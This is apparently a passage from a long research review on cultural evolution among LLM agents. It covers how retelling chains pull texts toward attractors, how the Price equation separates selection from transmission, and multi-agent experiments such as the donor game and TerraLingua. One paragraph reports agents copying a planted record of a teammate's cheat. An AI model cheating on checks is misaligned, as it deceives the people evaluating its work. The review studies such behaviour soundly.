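| Negative, social or biologically counterintuitive | The hairs of a chin become spiders | 8 |

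ChatGPT also tended to resolve ambiguous details negatively. In one story, a man took an old woman's bag, which could have been help or theft.

All five of ChatGPT's preferences matched people's, with some differences. People kept gossip and other social information equally well, whereas ChatGPT kept more of the gossip. Early in the human chains, people kept more of the details that broke gender stereotypes, and only later kept more of those that fit them. From its first summary, ChatGPT kept more of the details that fit the stereotypes. Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute the model's biases to its training data, which people with the same biases wrote and shared.

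Most of the change happened in the first summary, as it does with people, and the next two changed the text only slightly. A single summary would have been enough to reveal the biases, so the experiment is good evidence about the model's defaults but weak evidence that changes build up as agents pass a text along.

The result also depends on what researchers measure. In *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, 1,068 people rated the emotions in retellings, and the emotions stayed stable. Human retellers also added more new material than ChatGPT did. Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted only which original details survived. Both results can be true if retellers keep the bad events but add new material that balances them.

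### Bursts of change

In March 2024, Perez and colleagues published a much longer chain of 50 agents, in which the first made up a story and the others rewrote it in turn. The story would pass through several agents unchanged and then change suddenly. From about the 14th agent to the 41st, the versions stayed close in meaning, so Perez and colleagues suspected an attractor. The word "magic" lasted almost to the end of the chain, while "learn" soon disappeared. Studies of human culture have found similar bursts of change, but this was a single chain, and a model that picks its words partly at random could produce a few bursts and pauses by chance.

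Perez and colleagues also ran groups of ten agents for ten generations, five times per condition. Stories became alike fastest when every agent read every other agent's story, more slowly when the agents formed two loosely connected cliques, and slowest when they formed a circle. Another comparison used instructions that described some agents as creative and others as uncreative. Groups with equal numbers of each behaved more like all-creative groups than like an average of the two types. One possible reason is that an uncreative agent can copy an altered story faithfully but can't restore the original, which it has never seen. They call all these results preliminary.

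### How to measure an attractor

Many of the same researchers then ran a larger experiment, reported in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024). They started from 20 texts written by people: ten news articles, five scientific abstracts and five social media comments. All the agents in a chain received the same one of three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it to write a new text, or continue it. The experiment used six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. The researchers ran five chains of 50 agents for each combination of text, instruction and model, for a total of 1,800 chains.

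Software scored each version on its toxicity (the estimated probability that the text is rude or disrespectful), positivity (from −1 to 1), difficulty (roughly the years of schooling a reader needs) and length in characters.

One starting text was an angry comment to somebody who had mocked the writer's service in Vietnam. After GPT-3.5 had rephrased it fifty times, it was a calm note ending the friendship. A chain in which each agent took inspiration from the previous text ended with advice on forming "genuine connections", and a chain in which each agent continued the previous text ended with a eulogy for a dear friend.

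To estimate an attractor, Perez and colleagues plotted each chain's final value against its starting value and fitted a straight line:

final value = I + s × starting value.

The slope *s* is the share of a starting difference that remains after 50 retellings. The attractor's strength is 1 − *s*, so it is 0 if texts keep all their differences and 1 if they lose them all. Its position is the value that another 50 retellings would leave unchanged. Solving *x* = *I* + *sx* gives

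position = I / (1 − s).

Suppose, using invented figures, that *I* is 0.4 and *s* is 0.2 for positivity. The strength is then 0.8 and the position is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. A gloomy text that starts at −0.6 should reach 0.4 + 0.2 × (−0.6) = 0.28 after 50 retellings. If the same rule holds for the next 50, the text should reach 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.28 = 0.456.

If every retelling closes the same fraction of the remaining gap between the text and the attractor, each one leaves 0.2^(1/50), or about 97 per cent, of that gap.

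| Retellings | Gloomy text | Cheerful text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.60 | 0.90 |
| 1 | −0.57 | 0.89 |
| 10 | −0.30 | 0.79 |
| 25 | 0.01 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Someone who tested this model on a single retelling would hardly notice the pull, yet 50 retellings remove most of the difference.

Real chains may not change this evenly. The line uses only the first and last texts, so it would give the same strength if the first agent did all the rewriting and the other 49 copied it. Perez and colleagues therefore compared the texts at each later step with those after the first retelling. In most combinations of model, task and property, the difference grew steadily along the chain, especially when the instruction left more freedom. Much of the change therefore built up over successive retellings, unlike in the ChatGPT summaries.

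A high strength doesn't guarantee that texts converge. If every chain ended at a random value, the final values would have no relation to the starting ones, so *s* would be zero and the strength would be 1. For texts to converge, the final values must also lie close together. The final toxicity values did, forming a narrow peak near zero. For positivity, the chains on both Llama models ended in two separate peaks, and a single line may place the attractor between them, where few texts end up.

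### Which tasks and properties show the strongest pull

Continuing a text produced the strongest pull, followed by taking inspiration from it and then rephrasing it. The pull was 0.22 to 0.42 stronger for continuing than for rephrasing (95 per cent credible interval). To test whether the freedom each task allowed explained the difference, Perez and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to make changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". More freedom strengthened the pull on every property except length, perhaps because the model interpreted a radical change as a change of content.

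Toxicity had the strongest attractors of the four properties, and length had the weakest on average. Toxicity's attractors were stronger than length's by 0.24 to 0.47.

GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B pulled texts less strongly than GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral did. On average, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B shortened texts, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral lengthened them. A formal comparison of the positions the models pulled texts toward found no differences for length. This is weak evidence that the models are alike, because the data hardly narrowed the uncertainty assumed before the analysis.

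Developers can move an attractor, perhaps without intending to. Perez and colleagues compared versions of two models from before and after they were trained to follow instructions. The training strengthened the pull on toxicity and weakened the pull on difficulty, and the trained models' texts ended up shorter but more difficult. A test of single outputs can also rank models wrongly. On one of the 20 texts, Mistral 7B was less toxic than Llama 3 8B after the first retelling, but more toxic by the ninth.

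### The same pull on the wiki

The copying rule from the OpenAI agents' wiki is also linear. An agent there writes form A with probability m_A + (1 − m_A − m_B) r, where *r* is A's share of the uses it can see. In the notation of the telephone game, *I* is m_A and *s* is 1 − m_A − m_B. The strength is therefore m_A + m_B, and the position is m_A/(m_A + m_B), which is the page's resting share. Both experiments measure the pull of the model default. De Marzo and colleagues' habit totals (m_A + m_B) range from 0.09 for coined names to 0.28 for habits of style. These are strengths for a single act of writing, whereas Perez and colleagues' strengths cover 50 acts.

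The comparison also shows that a lasting record helps differences persist. Suppose that each wiki agent had the same habits but saw only the latest use of a convention, as in a game of telephone. After 20 uses, the gap between the expected share and the resting share would shrink to 0.91²⁰, or 15 per cent of its original size, for coined names and to about half a per cent for near-synonyms. On a page that keeps every earlier use, 79 and 54 per cent of the gap would remain, respectively. A transmission chain, in which each version replaces the last, is therefore an unusually harsh test of whether differences can last.

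### Newer models and mixed chains

No study reviewed here reran the 2024 texts and instructions on current models, so nobody knows exactly how far those attractors have moved. But newer models clearly still have them. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran chains of 100 agents on Gemini 3 Flash, with 100 chains for each starting text. Each agent had to share the important parts of a message with the next.

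Ten of the texts stated the same facts about artificial sweeteners with different degrees of certainty, from "speculative" to "mathematical fact". On a scale from 0 to 10, their certainty initially ranged from 2.4 to 7.2, but their final averages were all around 4.4, within 0.6 of one another. The gap between the more hedged half and the more assertive half shrank from 3.06 points to 0.25, which gives a slope of about 0.08 and a strength of 0.92. The reported effect size implies that the final certainty of individual chains had a standard deviation below 0.6 in each half, so the individual texts converged as well as the averages.

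Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that the model penalises overclaiming more than hedging, because the most assertive texts moved further than the most hedged ones. But the most assertive texts also started further from 4.4 (2.8 points away, against 2.0 for the most hedged), so an equally strong pull towards 4.4 from either side would produce much the same result.

In another experiment, 100 chains began with a news article about library renovations in a city called Riverside. On average, 8.8 of the article's 26 details survived, and the text shrank from 195 words to about 50. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The city's name survived in every chain. Hedges typically lasted one retelling, so a warning that costs were "likely to increase" could lose the word "likely".

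Some emotions also survived retelling better than others. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five posts about a change of job, each expressing a different emotion. After 100 retellings, 96 per cent of the anxious posts were still mainly anxious and 94 per cent of the angry ones were still angry, but only 4 per cent of the disgusted ones were still disgusted, and most had become hopeful. When an additional agent rewrote the final texts for a human reader instead of another agent, the share of anxious posts that were still anxious fell from 96 to 27 per cent.

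An instruction can also hide agents' tendency to change a text. An earlier study of a telephone game with 15 agents reported that messages survived well, but the agents had been told to pass them on "as accurately as possible". *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) repeated the game without that instruction, and again with an instruction to be inaccurate, and concluded that the high fidelity came from the prompt.

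Chains that mix models give less consistent results. When Perez and colleagues alternated Mistral 7B with Llama 3 8B, the attractor often, but not always, lay between those of the two models. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) used Mistral 7B and a newer Llama to translate news articles from English into another language and back, 100 times. In one chain through Thai, a lorry driver fined by a court for losing a load became a small car that received $50,000 in compensation. Chains through Thai lost facts about five times as fast as chains through French. When the researchers picked one of the two models at random for each translation, the Thai chains lost facts faster than Llama did alone but more slowly than Mistral did alone. Mixing did not help the French chains, which lost facts about as fast as Mistral did alone. These measures compare each version with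 the original, so they show how far texts drifted but not whether they drifted towards the same attractor.

Training can also pull texts toward a common form. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes successive models that learned from earlier models' output. Over ten generations, five separate lines of models became more alike, their grammar became more regular, and they used fewer types of sentence construction. The changes shrank steadily from the seventh generation to the tenth, and a fitted curve predicts that 95 per cent of the convergence would be complete by generation 17.

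### Lost differences and lasting traditions

Biologists estimate a trait's heritability from the slope of a line relating offspring to parents, and *s* can serve the same purpose for texts. When *s* is near zero for a property, as it often is for toxicity, the last text in a chain resembles its own ancestor in that property no more than it resembles the ancestors of other chains. By Godfrey-Smith's standard, the property has no heredity over 50 retellings. It may still be strongly inherited from one agent to the next, since each step in the worked example preserved 97 per cent of a difference.

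The pull can also preserve a tradition. Agents that rewrite everything can't keep a text intact by copying it, but its form can stay stable without selection if they all push it in the same direction, as Sperber's followers argue. However, it would be odd to call politeness after 50 retellings a tradition when an agent working alone would probably have written politely too.

Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, looked for traditions in texts that agents had to keep rewriting. They gave groups of three agents a shared store and told them to "Explore and play!" for 100 cycles. Some groups combined Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and others had two Kimi agents and one Gemini agent. The agents remembered nothing from one cycle to the next. A program gradually scrambled the letters in each stored text and deleted it after about 16 cycles, so agents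 had to read a text and write it again to keep it longer.

Names and phrases nevertheless lasted well beyond 16 cycles, and a few names lasted for almost a whole run. Many, such as "Ghost-Orchard" and "Pressure Valleys", appeared in only one of the ten runs. Jones and Hauert interpret this as culture in Sperber's sense. I think the names are better evidence of copying, because an attractor should bring every run to the same names. But ten runs are too few to establish that a name is peculiar to one group. "Lyra" and "Aetheria" appeared in only one run, but they sound like names a model might give to any fantasy world. The store decayed in every run, so it is unclear whether the need to rewrite helped the names survive.

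A text can lose some of its original properties and keep others. After 50 rephrasings, the complaint about Vietnam had lost its insults but still mentioned Vietnam, and all the chains that dropped the article's hedges kept the name "Riverside". A researcher who measured only tone or certainty would therefore conclude that agents preserve much less of a text than one who tracked only names.

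## Is there selection among what agents copy?

In a telephone game each text has exactly one successor, so one version can't spread at the expense of another, and all the change comes from rewriting. In a group, agents can read several texts and pass on only some of them, so a trait can spread through selection as well as mutation bias. The Price equation is the standard tool for separating the two.

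### The Price equation

George Price, a former chemist, derived the equation around 1970 while working on evolutionary theory in London. It compares an earlier population with a later one, and it requires a record of who in the later population descended from, or learned from, whom in the earlier one. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives the usual form:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

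- *z* is the trait, expressed as a number, of one member of the earlier population. The average is *z̄*, and Δ*z̄* is the change in that average between the two populations.
- *w* is that member's fitness, here the number of later agents that learned from it. The average is *w̄*.
- Δ*z* is the average difference between those learners and the member they learned from.
- Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance of fitness and trait: the average of *w* × *z*, minus *w̄* × *z̄*. It is positive if members with a high *z* attract more learners. This is the selection term.
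- E(*w* Δ*z*) is the average of *w* × Δ*z*, so changes to a widely copied trait count for more. This is the transmission term. Frank stresses that it covers everything other than selection.

Suppose four agents give away 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of what they own, an average of 50. Four newcomers replace them. None copies the first agent, one copies the second, one copies the third, and two copy the fourth. Each newcomer gives 5 points more than the agent it copied, so the newcomers give 45, 65, 85 and 85 per cent. The average rises by 20 points, to 70.

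Each old agent has one learner on average, so *w̄* is 1. The average of *w* × *z* is (0 × 20 + 1 × 40 + 1 × 60 + 2 × 80)/4 = 65, which makes the covariance 65 − 50 = 15. The transmission term is (0 + 5 + 5 + 2 × 5)/4 = 5. Selection therefore accounts for 15 of the 20 points. Other histories lead to the same average:

| Learners of the agents giving 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent | Change each newcomer makes | Selection term | Transmission term | Total change |
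|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 2 | +5 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | +20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 2, 1, 1, 0 | +35 | −15 | 35 | 20 |

In the last row, generosity spreads even though newcomers prefer to learn from stingy agents. Nettle (2020) makes this point in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* with three simulated populations of 1,000 singers. In the first, learners preferred teachers with simple songs. In the second, they chose teachers at random but forgot the difficult parts. In the third, they preferred complex songs but forgot even more. Songs became simpler in all three populations, and the graphs look almost identical.

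Nettle explains that biologists can usually ignore the transmission term because errors in copying DNA have no consistent direction with respect to their usefulness. Researchers who study culture can't ignore it, and doing so would be especially unwise for LLM agents because some models pull texts strongly towards an attractor.

Chance alone can also produce a covariance in the selection term. If each of the four newcomers picked an agent to copy at random, the covariance would be 15 or more in 35 of the 256 possible outcomes, or about 14 per cent of the time. In *Price's equation made clear*, Gardner (2020) removes chance by using each member's expected fitness instead of its actual number of successors. Experimenters can approximate expected fitness by repeating a run many times.

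The equation can't predict what agents will copy next, but it specifies what a researcher must measure before attributing a change to selection. Some critics call it empty because it is true by definition. One group compared it to a footballer's advice to win by scoring more goals than the other team, but Gardner replies that someone learning football needs to know that.

### Ten generations of the donor game

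Vallinder and Hughes ran the best-known early experiment in 2024:

1. Twelve agents on the same model read the rules, and each writes a short strategy.
2. Every agent starts with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, the program pairs the agents at random and makes one of each pair the donor. The donor gives up as much as it likes, and its partner receives double.
3. Before deciding, the donor sees what its partner gave when last a donor, what the recipient of that gift had given before, and so on for up to three rounds. No two agents meet twice.
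4. The six richest agents survive. Six newcomers read the survivors' strategies and scores, and the prompt asks them to modify this advice into a strategy of their own.
5. The new group plays, and the cycle continues for ten generations.

Agents would finish with 30,720 units on average if every donor gave everything, and with 10 if nobody gave anything. But a gift always leaves the donor with fewer units, so an individual gains from generosity only if later donors reward it.

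With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average wealth rose over the generations. With GPT-4o it fell in all five runs, though only slightly in absolute terms. Gemini 1.5 Flash was erratic, and several of its runs improved and then crashed. Cooperation failed to develop in two of Claude's five runs. In those two, the first generation gave away 44 and 47 per cent on average, compared with 50, 53 and 54 per cent in the three successful runs. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation develops only when initial giving is above some threshold, but five runs are too few to establish this.

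The strategies also grew more elaborate. One first-generation Claude agent planned to open with a gift of 40 per cent. A tenth-generation agent opened with 62 per cent and then set its gifts using a weighted average of earlier ones, with a cap, a minimum and a penalty for partners who had given less than 24 per cent. A first-generation GPT-4o strategy opened with 20 per cent, and a tenth-generation one opened with 6 per cent.

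Vallinder and Hughes offer three explanations for Claude's rise. Its agents may have started out more generous, although Gemini's began almost as generously. Their strategies may have punished free-riders, so that cooperators were more likely to survive. Or mutation may have been biased, with newcomers tending to make the advice more generous as they rewrote it.

The design makes the last two easy to separate in principle. Let *S* be the average gift planned by the survivors, *D* by the discarded agents and *N* by the newcomers. All newcomers read all the survivors' advice, so each survivor can count as having two successors (itself and a full share of the newcomers), while each discarded agent has none. If survivors keep their plans, the Price equation reduces to

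change in average gift = (S − D)/2 + (N − S)/2.

The first part is selection and the second is transmission. Suppose the average is 52 per cent for survivors, 48 for discarded agents and 58 for newcomers. The overall average then rises by 5 points, 2 from selection and 3 from transmission.

The evidence for selection is thin. Survivors were more generous than discarded agents in six generations of the most successful Claude run and in two generations of the most successful GPT-4o run. Vallinder and Hughes call the effect quite weak. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors who had advised them, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous, as a mutation bias would predict. They describe this observation as anecdotal and leave a proper test to future work, since it would require comparing new agents' strategies against a fixed background population.

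A bias of this kind may come from reasoning. The prompt gave newcomers the rules and included the fact that the best half would survive, so an agent could work out that a more generous group would be richer. In the Price equation, the effect of such reasoning counts as change during transmission, even when it improves the strategy.

In a variant, donors could punish a partner by spending some of their own units to destroy twice as many of the partner's. Claude groups ended up richer with this option, although they used it in only 0.06 per cent of encounters. That seems too rare for punishment to have removed many free-riders. Having the option may have changed what agents wrote, or the difference may partly be chance, since Claude's runs varied widely. Gemini agents punished in 14 per cent of encounters and became much poorer.

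### A market with a neutral condition

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, from October 2026, was designed to separate selection from mutation bias. Each run had 20 agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that differed only in their standing instructions. In each of 25 rounds, they all had to solve the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), without a calculator. Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. The rest depended on the condition:

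- In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units.
- In the token market, mistakes were free, but each token of output cost one unit. (Tokens are the word fragments in which companies measure and bill a model's output.)
- In the neutral condition, there was no money, and the program removed two agents at random every round.

When an agent went bankrupt, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors, and Claude rewrote that agent's instructions "with variation" for a replacement. In the neutral condition, the program picked the agent to copy at random. Neither the agents nor Claude had access to the payment rules. The agents also had no memory and received no feedback, so they couldn't have adjusted their behaviour to the market on purpose.

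An agent in the accuracy market needed to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even. At the initial accuracy of 37 per cent, it would lose an average of 215 units a round and last about five rounds. In the token market, any answer longer than 100 tokens lost money.

The researchers ran each condition ten times. The table gives averages over those runs.

| Condition | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founders with descendants at the end, out of 20 | Final agents from the most successful founder |
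|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Token market | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, accuracy rose by 57 points in the accuracy market, but selection may not explain the whole rise. Accuracy also rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, where success had no effect on who was copied. Claude apparently tends to rewrite instructions in ways that make agents work more carefully. The 29-point rise was not statistically significant after correction for the paper's 12 tests (p = 0.117; 0.039 before correction). With only ten runs, however, that is weak evidence against this bias, and the paper does not rule it out.

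The 28-point difference between the accuracy market's rise (57 points) and the neutral runs' rise (29 points) is not a reliable measure of selection's effect. The neutral runs replaced about 48 agents each and the accuracy market only about 19, so any mutation bias had far more opportunities to act in the neutral runs. It therefore probably accounts for less than 29 points of the accuracy market's rise. Final accuracy was significantly higher in that market than in the neutral condition (p = 0.041). Token use was not significantly higher, so selection may have contributed little to the longer answers there.

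The clearest result comes from the token market, which replaced agents about as fast as the neutral condition did but ended with 10 per cent correct answers instead of 67. Selection lowered accuracy even though rewriting alone seems to raise it. This is like Nettle's third group of singers, except that here selection was stronger. The comparison with the neutral condition assumes that rewriting has the same bias for all instructions, which may not hold once they contain phrases like "Silence is mandatory".

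Agents in that market that wrote out their working were usually more accurate, but they always paid for the extra tokens. Across all the agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. A Price equation for accuracy would therefore show a negative selection term, even though the market didn't penalise accuracy itself. The covariance shows which agents left more successors, but not which trait was responsible.

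The counts of surviving founder lineages also show that some agents in the token market left far more successors than random replacement allows. Eight of ten token-market runs ended with every agent descended from one founder, which never happened in the neutral runs. The loss of most lineages is not in itself a sign of selection, since about 13 of the 20 founding lineages died out by chance even in the neutral runs. The counts measure only how unequal fitness was, so finding what the successful lineages had in common also requires looking at how behaviour changed.

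The agents in this market never read anything another agent wrote. The researchers describe the design as "akin to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function". The study is good evidence that LLM agents' instructions can evolve by selection when a program does the copying, but much weaker evidence about what agents would copy from each other.

### Imitating the successful

People may provide a milder kind of selection. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, 512 simulated users imitate more successful peers. Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) first wrote thousands of strategies as computer code, some when prompted for a collective attitude and some for a selfish one. The program then drew each user's strategy from those that the user's model had written for the user's attitude.

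The strategies played three games in which individuals gain at the group's expense: paying into a common fund, contributing to prevent a disaster, and harvesting a resource that can run out. After each generation, every user compared payoffs with one randomly chosen peer and copied the peer's model and attitude with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(peer's payoff − own payoff))).

Payoffs range from 0 to 1, and *β* sets the strength of selection. With *β* = 1, a user copies an equally successful peer half the time, and even the worst-off user copies the best-off peer only 73 per cent of the time. This preference for successful peers is weak, but it applied over 2,000 generations.

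In groups of 64, it was enough to make selfishness dominant. The table shows the share of users with a collective attitude at the end of 100 runs:

| Game, in groups of 64 | β = 0.25 | β = 1 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common fund | 23% | 11% | 4% |
| Disaster prevention | 24% | 9% | 3% |
| Shared resource | 36% | 19% | 6% |

Mutation bias can't explain these figures, because random changes of attitude were equally likely in both directions. Without selection, the share should average 50 per cent, but it fell further below that as *β* increased. The outcomes were poor for everyone, with groups at *β* = 1 achieving only 4 to 23 per cent of the possible range of welfare, depending on the game.

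Collective attitudes survived better in small groups. In groups of four, 40 per cent of users kept a collective attitude in the common fund game and 56 per cent in the shared resource game, though only 18 per cent did in disaster prevention. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* suggests that selection between groups explains this. If half the users are collective, one in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of collective users, who can then do well enough to attract imitators. A group of 64 like that would practically never form. Contributors also lose less in a small group. The common fund doubles each contribution and divides it equally, so contributors get back half of what they put in when there are four players, but only about 3 per cent when there are 64.

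The language models wrote the strategies in advance, and the formula alone determined which ones were copied. Real users may also stay with a familiar product or misjudge how well others are doing, which the simulation does not model.

### Who decides what survives?

In all three experiments, the researchers set the rule that decides which variants persist: discard the poorer half, replace bankrupt agents, or imitate better-paid ones. A sceptic can fairly object that this is selective breeding. The experiments show that such rules work on LLM agents, sometimes with unintended results such as the collapse in accuracy. They don't show whether agents would select anything without the rule.

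The objection goes too far if it demands that people have no part in the environment. Researchers always choose the task, but that doesn't mean they choose which variants spread, just as a farmer who plants a field doesn't decide which weeds will spread in it. The objection should apply only when someone outside the group has fixed who copies whom. When selection arises within a society, agents encounter several variants, and some spread because of how the agents respond to them or because of what the variants do for their users.

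In a few simulations, a model helps decide what gets copied. In *Evolutionary Ecology of Words* (Suzuki and Arita, 2025), 80 agents wander over a grid, each carrying the name of an animal. When two meet, a small Google model picks the stronger animal, and the winner's name replaces the loser's. Names also occasionally mutate into those of similar species. Different trials ended with blue whales, Bengal tigers or the extinct shark megalodon in the lead. In a longer run with 200 agents, a poisonous frog was dominant for a long time before a malaria parasite took over, so the model did not judge strength by size alone. The model selects the winners, but the researchers chose the question and made the loser adopt the winner's name. A neutral control that picked winners at random would show how much of the shift towards fearsome animals comes from mutation.

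Other simulations let agents reproduce. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents gathered energy in a simple world and produced offspring without being told to. Most reproduced as soon as they had little more than the minimum energy required, while others built up larger reserves first. This could lead to selection, because agents that gather energy well can leave more offspring. But the agents started out identical, so unequal reproduction could change the population only if offspring inherited differences in behavior that their parents had developed.

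*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) describes a condition in which every agent survives but not every agent reproduces, so agents compete to be chosen as mates. Attacks made up 9 to 14 per cent of actions when agents competed to survive, but disappeared in this condition. This is weak evidence of selection against aggression, because each agent may have concluded from its situation that attacking a potential mate was a bad idea. Attacks could then disappear even if more and less aggressive agents reproduced equally.

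The most relevant experiments let agents see how well others are doing. Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, had ten agents choose among 25 options with different average payoffs over 100 rounds. Each agent pursued only its own reward. Before choosing, an agent could pick one peer and see that peer's latest choice and payoff. The experiment removed no agents and did not require copying.

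Better options did spread. In 93 per cent of the comparable cases, the option that an agent running OpenAI's small open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B copied had a higher average payoff than the best one it had found by itself. This is close to selection by agents, but it doesn't show that they chose well among their peers, because copying a random peer would also be an improvement if most peers had already found something good. Testing whether they chose well would require a comparison, missing here, with agents that receive a random peer's choice or that see payoffs shuffled among the options.

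Jha and colleagues also let agents write, copy and revise skill files, which are instructions for solving a type of task. By the end, most agents' files traced back to one or two of the population's first revisions. This is not enough to show selection, because ancestry also narrows under random copying, as it did in the neutral runs of the simulated market.

Agents don't always use the information they have about success. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026), groups of 16 agents searched a grid for the square with the highest payoff. Each agent saw where three neighbours had searched and what they had earned. Agents copied their neighbours' locations, but the payoffs had little effect on which locations they copied. Copying therefore did little to favour better locations.

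The experiment also had little variation for selection to act on, because agents without further instructions tended to start in the middle of the grid, as copies of one model might. Adding a sentence that told them to make the first choice at random raised the group's earnings by more than three times the difference between the best and worst communication networks.

Perhaps the best controlled evidence that agents copy selectively comes from an experiment in which Vaid planted a record of a teammate's cheat. Agents cheated less when an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance than when the acceptance stood. The cheat was otherwise the same, so its apparent success made agents more likely to copy it. But the experiment covers only one step of copying, from a planted record, and nobody has followed such a preference through several generations of agents.

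Outside the laboratory, the evidence is only suggestive. Short coined names succeeded on Moltbook, which may or may not reflect a preference for them. Neutral copying accounts well for the usernames on the OpenAI agents' wiki, which leaves little for selection to explain but doesn't rule it out.

So selection could plausibly arise within an agent society, and these studies have observed some of its components separately. But none of them has measured both terms of the Price equation in a group whose members chose for themselves what to copy.

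### Why measuring it is hard

Using the equation requires knowing who learned from whom. Nettle points out that this is often unclear in human culture, where two people may repeatedly revise each other's ideas until neither is the ancestor. If a song draws a little on hundreds of earlier songs, counting any one song's successors means very little. The same problem arises when an agent reads a long thread before writing.

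Some selection may also go unobserved. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) models agents that learn from a public collection of texts and add new ones to it, and notes that a model can favour certain texts by sampling several candidates and discarding the failures. If an agent reads one story, drafts five versions and publishes the best, an observer who sees only the published stories counts the difference between them as change during transmission. Someone with access to the drafts would see selection among them. Frank shows that one can account for this selection by applying the equation again, at a lower level, within the transmission term. The division between selection and transmission therefore depends partly on which texts the researcher counts.

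Influence is easier to measure in LLM agents than in people. A researcher who has saved an agent's context can delete one message and rerun the agent many times to see how much that message affected what the agent wrote. Repeating this for each message would estimate its influence on the next generation of texts, which is what *w* stands for. This would take a lot of compute for a long thread, and it could easily miss messages that matter only in combination.

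## Does anything accumulate across generations of agents?

Selection can keep the best available trait in use, but a group advances only if someone improves on that trait and others start from the improved version. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared this process to a ratchet, and Tennie, Call and Tomasello developed the comparison in 2009. Invention moves the ratchet forward and social learning stops it from slipping back, so each generation can start roughly where the last one finished. Many animals learn from one another, but their habits rarely build up in this way.

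### What an agent could have written anyway

Unlike a child, an LLM agent starts with a great deal of human cultural knowledge. If a simulated society produces a sensible guide to sharing food after 2,000 steps, its members may have improved the guide over many generations, or any one of them could have written it on the first day.

People seem to need prior knowledge to accumulate innovations, so having it does not rule out accumulation. In *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution*, Yaman, Tian and Lindström (2025) had 1,243 people combine items to make new ones, which they could then combine again. Some saw pictures of familiar things such as stones and branches, while the rest saw abstract symbols with the same hidden rules. Those who saw symbols did no better than chance, even when they could learn from other people. In a matching simulation, populations with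 both social learning and knowledge of what items are for discovered about twice as many items as populations with social learning alone.

For LLM agents, then, the baseline has to be what the model can do alone. Repeated gains count as accumulation only if later agents would do worse without what earlier agents left. Local facts are better test material than general advice, since no model can know from its training where food grows in a newly generated world. An experimenter could also use the abstract symbols from Yaman and colleagues' task, which would remove most of the advantage a model gets from its training.

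### Life and death in TerraLingua

*TerraLingua* is the most detailed attempt so far to let culture accumulate without a set goal. Twenty agents, all running on a 32-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, start at random positions on a 50-by-50 grid whose edges wrap around. Each agent begins with 50 units of energy, loses one per step and gains more by walking onto food. It dies when its energy runs out or after 100 steps. It can give energy to a neighbour, steal energy from one, or spend 50 units to produce a child, which inherits the parent's personality scores with random changes.

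At each step the agent sees its surroundings, any messages from nearby agents and a short note it wrote to itself on the previous step. It can also leave an artefact, a named text of up to 500 tokens that may last forever. Agents that reach the same square can read the text, edit it, carry it away or destroy it. One agent left path markers to find its way around, and others later used them to look for food. Other agents wrote survival guides that drew on earlier guides.

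Some sequences changed direction without obvious progress. Late in one run, an artefact called "command beacon" ordered everyone to report to a particular square. About a hundred steps later, a "freedom manifesto" declared such orders outdated, and after another 80 steps a new artefact threatened to punish unauthorised collaboration.

The researchers compared this core version with seven variations, running each five times for at most 3,000 steps. In the most informative variation, agents could create artefacts but not perceive them afterwards. Five others gave agents a 20-step history, removed their personalities, charged 10 units of energy per artefact, told agents to be creative, or omitted the prompt's closing paragraph, which invited agents to choose their own goals. The last combined plentiful food with the longer history.

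A single run could produce thousands of artefacts, so the researchers used Claude models to analyse the logs. For each artefact an agent created or modified, Claude Haiku 4.5 received the agent's reasoning, observations and memory, and a list of possible ancestors. It named the earlier artefacts the agent had reused, extended or taken inspiration from, and gave each link a confidence between 0 and 1. The researchers kept links of at least 0.7 and measured the longest chain in each run. The table gives averages for the conditions with published depths, and the last column divides depth by duration.

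| Condition | Steps before the run ended | Artefacts per agent | Longest chain | Links per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 1,671 | 5.3 | 175 | 10 |
| Artefacts unreadable | 2,251 | 3.3 | 51 | 2 |
| No closing paragraph | 1,590 | 2.3 | 152 | 10 |
| Longer history | 755 | 2.8 | 200 | 26 |
| Plentiful food and longer history | 419 | 3.7 | 102 | 24 |

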